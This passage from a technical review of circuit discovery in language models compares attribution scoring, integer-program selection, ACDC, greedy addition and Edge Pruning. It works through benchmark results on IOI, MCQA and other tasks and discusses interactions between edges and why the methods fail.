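where μ is the edge's mean score over the resamples and σ is the standard deviation, and kept the edge only if the whole interval lay on one side of a threshold. The filter is more lenient than it looks. The spread between resamples already estimates the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval too narrow. An edge with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 passes at a threshold of zero, though about one resample in ten would give it a negative score.

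Even so, adding the filter to greedy search raised CPR in all six settings. It improved CMD in only two and made it much worse elsewhere, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen on IOI. This is probably because the filter removes many edges with small or uncertain scores that matter in combination, which hurts the large circuits that make up most of the CMD area.

The other change is a quota of positive edges for CMD, where absolute ranking can select too many negative ones. A fixed share of the budget goes to the edges with the highest positive scores, and the rest goes to whatever has the highest absolute score. In the program, the quota becomes one more constraint:

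Σ xₑ over edges with a(e) > 0 ≥ quota × k.

With greedy search, the quota nearly halved GPT-2's CMD on IOI, from 0.041 to 0.022, and improved three settings out of six.

For the test sets, Nikankin and colleagues chose the combinations that had beaten greedy search in the most validation settings. For CMD, they used the program with a quota, and for CPR, the program with the filter.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, program and quota | CPR, greedy | CPR, program and filter |
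|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.490 | 2.506 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.266 | 2.509 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.616 | 5.452 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.061 | 1.093 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.877 | 1.915 |
| Gemma, ARC-Easy | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.910 | 1.892 |

Each combination won in four of the six settings, but most of the wins are tiny. None of the CMD improvements reaches 0.003, and the loss for Gemma on IOI is larger than all four improvements combined. For CPR, only Qwen's gain on IOI stands out, and it probably comes from the filter, since the program alone had lowered CPR in that setting.

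Differences this small are hard to interpret without error bars, which the paper does not report. On ARC-Easy, the CMD comparison reversed between the validation and test sets. Greedy search's CPR for GPT-2 on IOI fell from 2.93 on the validation set to 2.49 on the test set. Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.85 for EAP-IG in that setting on the public test set, so the implementation seems to matter far more than the selector.

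The quota's effect in the program was also inconsistent with the constraint as written. On the validation sets, quotas from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as no quota in all six settings, while quotas from 0.3 to 0.55 changed it in five. If the best circuit without a quota is at least 90% positive, it also satisfies a quota of 30%, so the lower quota should have no effect. The code may have dropped the quota when the solver could not meet it. Either way, the quota explains little of the test results, because the combination won on CMD only in the four settings where the chosen quota had made no difference on validation.

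### Score error or interaction

Nikankin and colleagues see a gap between attribution scores and "ground truth" edge importance, and suggest that better attribution could let the program achieve its full benefit. That would follow if each edge had the same importance whatever else was in the circuit. In the five-edge example, an edge's importance depends on the other edges, and a perfect solver given the exact noising scores keeps A1, A2 and A5, the worst of the ten possible circuits.

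*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* derives a version of the curvature formula for two edges that enter the same component. Their interaction depends on both edges together, so one cannot always split it into a fixed score for each edge that holds for every circuit.

Still, there is also evidence for score error. The sign filter raised CPR in every validation setting, even though it does not directly address interactions. Noisy scores are a particular problem for a good solver, because maximising the total favours edges whose scores happen to be too high. Greedy search has the same bias, but to a lesser extent because it maximises the total less effectively.

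Exact patching offers a cleaner comparison because it has no gradient error. If circuits built from exact scores are better than those built from estimates, score error was doing harm. If they are still poor, the likely cause is interaction. The results go both ways:

- For GPT-2 on IOI, exact scores are better. In the experiments by Hanna and colleagues, they quickly gave circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference.
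- On a task that asks GPT-2 for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, exact scores did not produce a highly faithful circuit. EAP-IG with KL divergence gave a fully faithful one at 2,000 edges.
- For Qwen, exact scores are much worse. Mueller and colleagues found this on MCQA, with a CMD of 0.36 compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG, as well as on IOI.

On this evidence, score error is the larger problem for GPT-2 on IOI. Interaction is probably the larger problem for Qwen, unless the smaller sample used for exact patching explains the result. If both are right, more accurate single-edge scores could help the integer program for GPT-2 but not for Qwen.

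A direct test would compare three numbers for the edges a circuit leaves out: the sum of their estimated scores, the sum of their exact single effects, and their joint effect. This is feasible for GPT-2 small, since Hanna and colleagues have already patched all 32,491 of its edges one by one. Nikankin and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their experiment shows that a higher total is not enough, but not which kind of error is responsible.

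### Correcting the gradient for interactions

Some newer methods still give each edge one score, but the score is meant to reflect interactions between components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which uses the edge attribution patching formula and changes only the backward pass, in three places.

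The new part concerns attention. A head computes a raw score for each position, and a softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1. If two positions hold the same information, lowering one raw score simply shifts weight to the other, and the output barely changes. The positions act as an OR gate inside a single head. Write rⱼ for the raw score of position j, wⱼ for its weight and hⱼ for the output's sensitivity to that weight. Then

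∂(output)/∂rⱼ = wⱼ Σ wₖ (hⱼ − hₖ), summed over the other positions k.

When every position with a substantial weight has the same h, the gradient is nearly zero. Suppose two matching positions each have a raw score of 4 and h = 1, and an irrelevant one has a raw score of 0 and h = 0. The weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient for either matching position is only 0.0045.

During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax with the raw scores divided by 2. This raises the irrelevant position's weight to 0.063, and the formula now gives 0.030. The gradient is now meant to approximate the effect of suppressing several raw scores together, so it no longer describes a small change to one. Edin and colleagues found this kind of self-repair in every input they tested across several language models, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and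 dataset.

GIM takes its other two changes from earlier work. It treats the LayerNorm divisor as a constant, which removes the compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 becomes 12 along one route and 15 along another, their product is 180, and setting the input to 0 reduces the product by 180. The linear estimate counts that loss once for each route and gives 360. The softmax and LayerNorm changes therefore correct scores that are too low because of redundancy, and the halving corrects scores that are too high because of mutual dependence.

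Edin and colleagues tested how much each part contributed only on a related task, which was scoring input tokens to explain a model's answers. The halving mattered most on that task, and the new softmax correction often made little difference. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes/no questions, removing the halving lowered one faithfulness measure from 0.59 to 0.09, while removing the softmax correction lowered it to 0.53.

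On the circuit benchmark, GIM raised average CPR from 1.56 for EAP-IG to 2.13 and scored higher in all eleven combinations of model and task. Average CMD was 0.07 for both. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing positive from negative edges, which helps only when the ranking uses signs. They also object to CMD because a method that correctly gives harmful edges large negative scores will include them in its small circuits and lose faithfulness. This objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit meant to match the full model needs those edges because the full model contains them too.

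GIM accounts for interactions inside attention heads, normalisation and multiplications. It has no term for a backup head that takes over from another head, and the score it gives an edge does not depend on which other edges the circuit includes. Edin and colleagues call the softmax correction naive because it assumes that any change reaches all the interacting positions at once.

### RelP, learned scorers and ensembles

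RelP, as used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the backward pass further by freezing the normalisation divisor, the attention weights and part of the MLP's nonlinearity at their values for the current prompt. The remaining computation is linear, except where an MLP multiplies two of its signals together. Doubling the input to such an MLP quadruples its output, so the input times the gradient is twice the output. Halving the gradient corrects this, so the scores add up to the output at every layer without the repeated passes that integrated gradients need.

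This conservation property holds for the simplified network, but the circuit has to work in the real one. Freezing the attention weights also blocks the gradient through queries and keys, which the S-inhibition heads use to steer the name movers on IOI. Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for freezing the attention weights.

RelP selected individual neurons very well. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Its advantage mostly disappears for edges between whole heads and MLP blocks. On five tasks with the same model, the best of several RelP variants had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution patching and slightly better than EAP-IG's 0.10. GIM's figures for those tasks average 0.11.

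Another option is to learn the scoring rule from known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a graph neural network on small models built to contain a known circuit. The network lets each edge's score depend on the edges around it. On 16 unseen cases, the median AUC for separating circuit edges from the rest was 0.946, and removing all communication between edges lowered it to 0.926. Information about neighbouring edges therefore helps a little, but the small models are a weak test of interactions. Like the Tracr models, they derive from compiled programs, and most of the Tracr models had almost no interactions.

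Combining several sets of scores is simpler. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, averaged the scores from plain edge attribution patching and two versions of integrated gradients. On the benchmark's private test set, this gave an average CPR of 1.59, the same as for EAP-IG alone. They then added scores from Edge Pruning, whose mask they initialized with EAP-IG scores. Average CPR rose to 1.83, and average CMD fell from 0.04 to 0.03, the same as for EAP-IG alone. Edge Pruning initialized this way reached an average CPR of 1.75 without averaging, so most of the gain came from Edge Pruning, the only one of these methods that takes joint effects into account.

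These are the public test results for the three settings that all five methods share:

| Scores | CPR: GPT-2 IOI | CPR: Qwen IOI | CPR: Qwen MCQA | CMD: GPT-2 IOI | CMD: Qwen IOI | CMD: Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Plain gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
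| Ensemble with Edge Pruning | 2.23 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Among these methods, GIM has the highest CPR except for GPT-2 on IOI, where exact patching is slightly ahead. CMD scores on IOI are so close to zero that the better methods hardly differ at two decimal places. On MCQA, the ensemble clearly has the best CMD, while GIM has twice the CPR of any other method but a worse CMD than EAP-IG, so the two measures can diverge widely.

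Better scores have therefore improved circuits much more than the exact solver has, at least when the aim is high task performance. Edin and colleagues did not combine GIM with the integer program, which would be the obvious way to test whether better scores make exact selection worthwhile.

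## Removing edges one at a time and measuring again

Every method in the previous section fixes its scores before it selects any edges. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) instead removes one edge, runs the model again, and tests the next edge with all the earlier removals still in place. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and it is still a common baseline.

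### The algorithm

Write G for the full graph, H for what is left of it, and KL(G‖H) for the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, averaged over the clean prompts. As in a faithfulness test, edges outside H carry their corrupted values. The search starts with H = G:

1. Visit the nodes in order, from the logits back to the embeddings.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Corrupt the edge e, along with everything removed so far, and measure the divergence again.
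3. Remove e permanently if KL(G‖H∖{e}) − KL(G‖H) < τ, where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise put it back.

There is no edge budget. A higher τ generally gives a smaller circuit, so researchers run several thresholds and choose among the results.

### What the threshold guarantees

Suppose the search removes r edges, and let Hᵢ be the circuit after the i-th removal. Then

KL(G‖Hᵣ) = Σ [KL(G‖Hᵢ) − KL(G‖Hᵢ₋₁)], summed over i = 1 to r,

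because the intermediate divergences cancel and KL(G‖H₀) = 0. Every term on the right is an increase that ACDC measured and found to be below τ. The total loss is therefore less than rτ.

This argument holds even when effects aren't additive, because each step measures an edge's own effect plus its interactions with the edges already removed. The total therefore includes each interaction exactly once, when the last of its edges is removed.

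The bound is very loose, however. In one run on IOI with GPT-2 small, τ was 0.00398 and ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. (This graph has three more edges per head than the one Hanna and colleagues use, presumably because it treats queries, keys and values as separate nodes.) The bound for the 32,480 removals is 129, whereas a circuit that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,257, or 10.8. The hand-found IOI circuit has a divergence of 0.44. To guarantee that level for this many removals, τ would have to be about 0.0000135.

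Other runs allow a comparison with the measured divergence. Conmy and colleagues give figures for a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task, in which a sequence of random words starts to repeat and the model must continue it.

| Model | Edges removed | τ | Bound | Measured divergence |
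|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring model | 1,119 | 0.005 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| Docstring model | 1,343 | 0.095 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-70M | about 890 | 0.00158 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | about 10,100 | 0.00063 | 6.4 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | about 77,100 | 0.00025 | 19 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | about 9,100 | 0.00158 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | about 78,500 | 0.00063 | 50 | 0.50 |

The bound is between 6 and 106 times the measured value. It assumes that every removal costs almost τ, but the average increase for Pythia-410M was only about 1.5% of τ. (Makou and colleagues print the removal rule without the subtraction, which would keep the final divergence itself below τ. Their results are at least 150 times τ, so their code presumably uses the increase.)

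The bound hardly matters in practice, because the search ends with a measured divergence. But neither the bound nor the measurement shows whether a different circuit of the same size would have been better.

### Order dependence

As in the five-edge example, removing one edge of a redundant pair makes the other necessary, so ACDC keeps the one it tests last.

The graph determines the order of the layers, but heads within a layer have no natural order. Conmy and colleagues usually processed heads from higher-numbered to lower-numbered. On a task that requires repeating earlier text, they found the opposite order was important for good results. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the order significantly affects how well ACDC recovers circuits.

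*All Circuits Lead to Rome* measured the effect of order on IOI circuits by shuffling the heads within each layer and keeping τ at 0.00398. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one. So about half of a typical circuit depended on the order. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values, the average circuit grew to 2,195 edges, but only 302 edges appeared in every run.

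The same paper describes three edges in GPT-2 small that form a path from the embeddings through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the logits. Zeroing any one of them leaves IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but zeroing any two reduces it to about 31%. A search based on accuracy would remove whichever edge it tested first and keep the other two. The large drop after a second removal is odd, because cutting a path a second time would normally have little further effect.

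Small changes in the prompts can also affect which edges are kept. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies, with three runs for each model and frequency condition. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with one set of words also helped with the others. The edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four larger models. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges selected in most runs. This worked well here, but in principle it could discard both members of a redundant pair if neither appears in most runs.

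ACDC also makes only one pass, so an edge it keeps early may become removable later. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed fixes this. Removing two edges together may still be possible.

### Greater-Than and the early failures

The best-known result in the ACDC paper is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it.

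This run used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between right and wrong numbers, instead of KL divergence. Across all thresholds, the AUC for separating the hand-found edges from the rest was 0.461 with this metric, which is worse than guessing, and 0.853 with KL divergence. The headline circuit therefore comes from one good threshold in a setting where the method generally did badly.

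Task metrics are a problem because the rule accepts any removal that improves performance. On IOI, some circuits reached a logit difference above 15, while the full model's was 4.11. Scoring circuits by how closely they matched the model's logit difference was unstable, because whether removing an edge appears to help then depends on whether the circuit is currently above or below the model's value. This makes the order of removal matter even more.

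Conmy and colleagues reported several other failures:

- On IOI, ACDC never found the negative name movers when it used logit difference. With KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds, along with heads that the known circuit does not contain.
- On the docstring task, a 34-edge circuit closely resembled the 37-edge one found by hand, but both preferred the wrong variable name on average. Their logit differences were −1.7 and −1.6, compared with +0.48 for the full model.
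- On two compiled Tracr programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.20. With zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly.

The docstring result also shows that matching a hand-found circuit is a weak test, because that circuit may not perform the task on its own.

### What the extra measurements cost and gain

Testing an edge takes a forward pass on every prompt. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so the number of passes grows no faster than that, although Syed and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. The tests still take a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues' extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

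Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, reran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, which took between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. Each run took fewer passes than there are edges, presumably because a node with no outgoing edges left cannot affect the output, so its incoming edges can be removed without testing. This would also explain why larger circuits took more passes.

The extra measurements seem to produce smaller circuits. Khadka compared ACDC with backward greedy search on EAP-IG scores, looking for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut. ACDC's circuits were smaller on eight of the ten behaviours. On IOI, for example, its circuit had 211 edges, compared with 1,000 for the score-based search.

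Makou and colleagues found an even larger gap on their copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99% at the same circuit sizes. But they used plain top-k selection, so disconnected edges may explain much of the difference. Khadka's comparison avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that measuring again helps.

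As a compromise, Syed and colleagues suggest discarding low-scoring edges with attribution patching and then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this recovered the hand-found circuit better than attribution patching alone. But the first step can remove a backup edge with a score near zero before ACDC tests it.

### When greedy addition has a guarantee

ACDC comes with no guarantee about how close its circuit is to the best one. Greedy addition does have such a guarantee, under conditions that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher established in 1978. Let F(C) = m(C) − m(∅) be the performance gained by switching on the edges in C. The guarantee needs two properties:

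- F is monotone, so adding an edge never lowers it.
- F has diminishing returns, also known as submodularity. If S is contained in T, adding an edge to S gains at least as much as adding it to T.

If both hold, adding the most helpful remaining edge at each of k steps achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible F with k edges. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio in general, according to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026).

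To prove this, let S* be the best set of k edges and S the current greedy set. Adding all of S* to S would close the gap F(S*) − F(S). With diminishing returns, the separate gains from the edges in S* add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one edge in S* closes at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy search picks an edge that is at least as good. After k additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

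Diminishing returns hold for redundant edges, since the second adds less once the first is on, but not for edges that only work together, where the first adds nothing and the second adds the pair's whole effect. If the AND pair in the five-edge example were worth 100 instead of 1, greedy addition would still stop at 3.5, while the best three edges would give 103.

Trained models violate both conditions. Negative name movers lower performance on IOI, so F is not monotone. Aghilar and colleagues' synergy score measures the largest violation of diminishing returns for a pair of heads, and it was clearly positive for most of the groups of pairs in their ten-head experiment.

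Das and Kempe introduced a weaker condition in *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), where they studied how to choose variables for a regression. Their submodularity ratio γ compares separate gains with joint gains:

γ = min Σ [F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S)] / [F(S ∪ T) − F(S)],

where the sum runs over the edges e in T. The minimum is over all sets S and all sets T of at most k further edges that raise F when added together. With diminishing returns, γ is at least 1. If separate gains can be as little as half of the joint gain, γ is 0.5.

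*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, shows that the proof barely changes. Some edge now closes at least γ/k of the gap, so greedy addition achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. In Das and Kempe's regression experiments, the ratio γ predicted the performance of greedy methods much better than earlier measures did.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of γ for circuits, but for edges on IOI the definition implies that γ is zero. If every edge is corrupted and a single one is switched on, only the direct edge from the embeddings to the logits could change the output, because disconnected edges have no effect. On IOI, that edge carries the same value in both runs because both prompts end with the same word. Every separate gain is therefore zero, while a working circuit has a positive joint gain.

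Adding edges greedily therefore fails at the first step on this task. Removal avoids the problem because cutting any necessary edge from the full model visibly worsens its performance. Measuring γ would be more informative for whole attention heads, since restoring one name mover alone does raise the logit difference.

### Learning which edges to remove

ACDC starts from scratch for every behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single neural network, the policy, to remove edges from GPT-2 small across many behaviours.

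For each behaviour, the policy starts with the 3,000 edges that have the highest EAP-IG scores. It can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each action, one forward pass measures the faithfulness f of what is left. With n edges remaining and a target faithfulness t, the value of a circuit is

Φ = (1 − n/3000) − 5 max(0, t − f),

and the reward for each action is the change in Φ. As with ACDC's steps, the changes add up to the difference between the final and initial values, apart from a slight discount on later rewards. The target is the faithfulness of the full 3,000-edge set. Below the target, removing 300 more edges is worth a loss of 0.02 in faithfulness.

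The policy rescores the remaining edges after each pick within a batch. Khadka says this lets it avoid removing two edges that only matter together. But the network receives information about the other edges as averages and maxima over the whole set, plus a few overall figures such as the current faithfulness, so it is hard to see how it could recognise a particular redundant pair.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, and then tested it on seven new ones. Without further training, the policy produced circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.83 on a simple syllogism. A short round of extra training on each behaviour reduced the range to 290–700 edges and raised faithfulness to at least 0.89.

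The best evidence for transfer is that policies trained from scratch on the same behaviours kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges, even with more than twice as many training rounds. The transferred policy also does more than copy the attribution ranking. Between 30% and 50% of its edges would not be in a top-k circuit of the same size, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

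Khadka also reports that the circuits contain nearly all the components that earlier studies identified by hand. This is weaker evidence, because several hundred edges could connect to many of GPT-2's 144 heads by chance.

The table gives circuit sizes for a target faithfulness of 0.9. An asterisk marks circuits that fell short of it.

| Behaviour | ACDC | ACDC passes | EAP-IG search | Learned policy |
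|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725* |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 3,000* | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country–capital | 113* | 5,171 | 3,000* | 650* |
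| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target for each of eight behaviours, and its circuit for acronyms was three edges larger than the smallest. It failed on country–capital, where its best faithfulness was 0.72, compared with 0.89 for the policy.

Once trained, the policy needs about 2,500 passes per behaviour, but training took about 600,000. At the average saving over ACDC, the policy would have to be used on roughly a hundred behaviours to save as many passes as training used. The last seven rows also include the extra training, which adds about 40,000 passes per behaviour, more than ACDC needed for any of them. Khadka acknowledges that the policy saves no compute overall and presents the policy as evidence that one learned procedure can work on new behaviours.

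The initial filter limits which circuits this method can find. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the policy to handle. The filter also has the same weakness as Syed and colleagues' compromise, because the policy cannot restore a backup edge that attribution scored too low to include.

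## Learning the whole set of edges at once

ACDC and greedy addition decide on edges one at a time. Mask-learning methods instead give each edge a mask value between off and on, and use gradient descent to adjust all the values together. Early versions masked whole components, and ACDC outperformed them. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied the masks to edges.

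### How Edge Pruning works

The model's own weights stay fixed. Each edge e gets a mask α(e), where 1 means clean, 0 means corrupted, and values in between mix the two. Write y(u) for node u's output in the current masked run and z′(u) for its stored corrupted output. Node v then receives

Σ [α(u→v) y(u) + (1 − α(u→v)) z′(u)], summed over all earlier nodes u.

Every node now reads its own mixture, so the model can't keep one running total in the residual stream. It has to store every earlier output separately, which takes much more memory.

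The masks are partly random during training. The OR gate of the five-edge example, built from ReLUs as before so that it outputs 3 × min(1, α₃ + α₄), shows why. Setting both masks to 0.5 gives the full output of 3, the same as setting one to 1 and the other to 0, and the total mask is also the same. But a circuit must either include an edge or leave it out. If each edge is instead fully on half the time, independently of the other, at least one is on in only three quarters of cases, and the average output drops to 2.25. Random switching therefore favors keeping one edge fully on and the other off, which still gives an output of 3.

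Bhaskar and colleagues use a distribution called the hard concrete, which produces many exact zeros and ones but still has a usable gradient. Each edge has a learned parameter θ. At every training step the method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes

x = σ(⅔ ln(r/(1 − r)) + θ),  α = min(1, max(0, 1.2x − 0.1)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly and cuts off the ends. At θ = 0, only about 5% of draws are exactly 0 or 1. At θ = 3, about 71% are exactly 1.

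The training loss is the KL divergence between the full model and the masked one, plus a penalty for missing a sparsity target:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and t is the target. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are also trained, in the opposite direction to the masks, so the penalty for missing the target grows while the circuit is off target. The target rises gradually from 0 to give the masks time to adjust.

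In the five-edge example, the squared penalty on distance from a target size can hold the search at three edges. A constant penalty per edge can't select the best three-edge circuit, because the optimum keeps four edges when the penalty is below 0.5 and only one when it is above 0.5.

Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node. An edge's effective mask is its own mask times the mask of its source node, so closing a node's mask removes all of that node's outgoing edges.

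The last step is rounding. The code averages all the mask values, uses that average as the share to keep, and searches for the threshold that keeps this share. The threshold was usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Where the interactions enter

Differentiating the loss L with respect to one mask gives

∂L/∂α(u→v) = (y(u) − z′(u)) · g(v),

where g(v) is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. This is the edge attribution patching formula with one change: both factors come from the masked run instead of the clean one. The masks on earlier edges affect y(u), and masks throughout the network affect g(v). Attribution patching takes this gradient once, with every mask at 1. Edge Pruning takes it again at each of 3,000 steps, as the other edges come and go.

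The OR gate shows the benefit of learning the edges together. With both masks at 1, both edges have zero gradient, and their noising scores are also zero. The sparsity penalty therefore lowers both masks. Once the masks sum to less than 1, each has a slope of 3, and the loss opposes further reduction. A method that scores edges once never lowers the masks far enough to measure that slope.

An AND gate's output is max(0, α₁ + α₂ − 1), so if the two masks ever add up to less than 1, both gradients vanish. Gradient descent then has no signal to restore either edge, even if the pair belongs in the best circuit. The problem is non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best one. Starting near the full model helps with AND gates because both edges affect the output from the start.

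### Results in 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with older methods in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns, using separate examples to find and test circuits. On pronouns and a single-template version of IOI, the older methods did about as well as Edge Pruning except at high sparsity. Edge Pruning had a larger advantage on IOI with 30 templates, where it matched ACDC's best comparable circuit while keeping roughly 400 edges instead of 1,050 (98.8% removed instead of 96.8%).

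They also varied the number of IOI examples, with all circuits at about 96.6% sparsity (some 1,100 edges):

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's time barely changes because the number of training steps is fixed. For scale, picking between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of about 0.69, so the attribution circuits are broken, not just imprecise. The attribution baseline is weak by later standards because it uses the plain gradient and top-k selection, without integrated gradients or a search that keeps the circuit connected.

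Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two compiled Tracr programs. ACDC had already recovered the same two circuits using zeros as replacement values, and most Tracr programs have almost no interactions, so this result is little evidence that Edge Pruning works when component effects interact.

The most ambitious experiment used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges, on true-or-false expressions such as "(True and False) or True". It produced two circuits, one from prompts with a plain instruction and one from prompts with three worked examples.

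| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The circuits keep under 0.04% of the edges and lose only two or three points of accuracy, which is impressive, but they are less faithful than their accuracy suggests. On its own type of prompt, each circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90–91% of the time. Some circuits' answers were wrong where the model's were right, and others were right where the model's were wrong, so the differences partly cancelled in the accuracy figure. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

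### Different seeds, different edges

Edge Pruning does not bound the total loss, even loosely as ACDC does. It provides only a measurement of the rounded circuit at the end.

With 12 random seeds on each of three tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues got nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence every time, but the edges varied more. For most pairs of circuits, the edges found in both made up 50–70% of the edges found in at least one. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares about 67–82% of its edges with the other. So about a fifth to a third of a typical circuit's edges depend on the seed, as Chen and colleagues' account of OR gates would suggest.

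Bhaskar and colleagues found more direct evidence of missing backups by removing each circuit edge twice, once from the full model and once from the circuit. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but removing some edges had no effect on the model and a small, clear effect on the circuit. An OR edge should behave this way when its alternative is missing, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit missed some backups. The sparsity penalty makes such omissions likely, because keeping the second of two redundant paths adds edges without improving faithfulness.

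Rounding can also introduce errors. If two interchangeable edges both finish at 0.5, any threshold keeps both or drops both. Keeping both leaves a redundant edge in the circuit, while dropping both loses the function entirely. Random masks make such ties less likely but don't rule them out.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a different kind of randomness. Each edge has a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. For each prompt, its mask takes

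- a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, with probability θ(1 − θ);
- the value 1, with probability θ − θ(1 − θ)/2;
- the value 0 otherwise.

The average mask is exactly θ. The mask is partial on a quarter of prompts at θ = 0.5 and on 9% of them at θ = 0.9.

Only draws that set the edge's mask between 0 and 1 update the edge. Averaging the slope of the loss over all mask values from 0 to 1 gives the difference in loss between the edge being off and on. The method therefore estimates how switching the edge on changes the loss, averaged over random circuits drawn from the current probabilities (with a few edges partly on).

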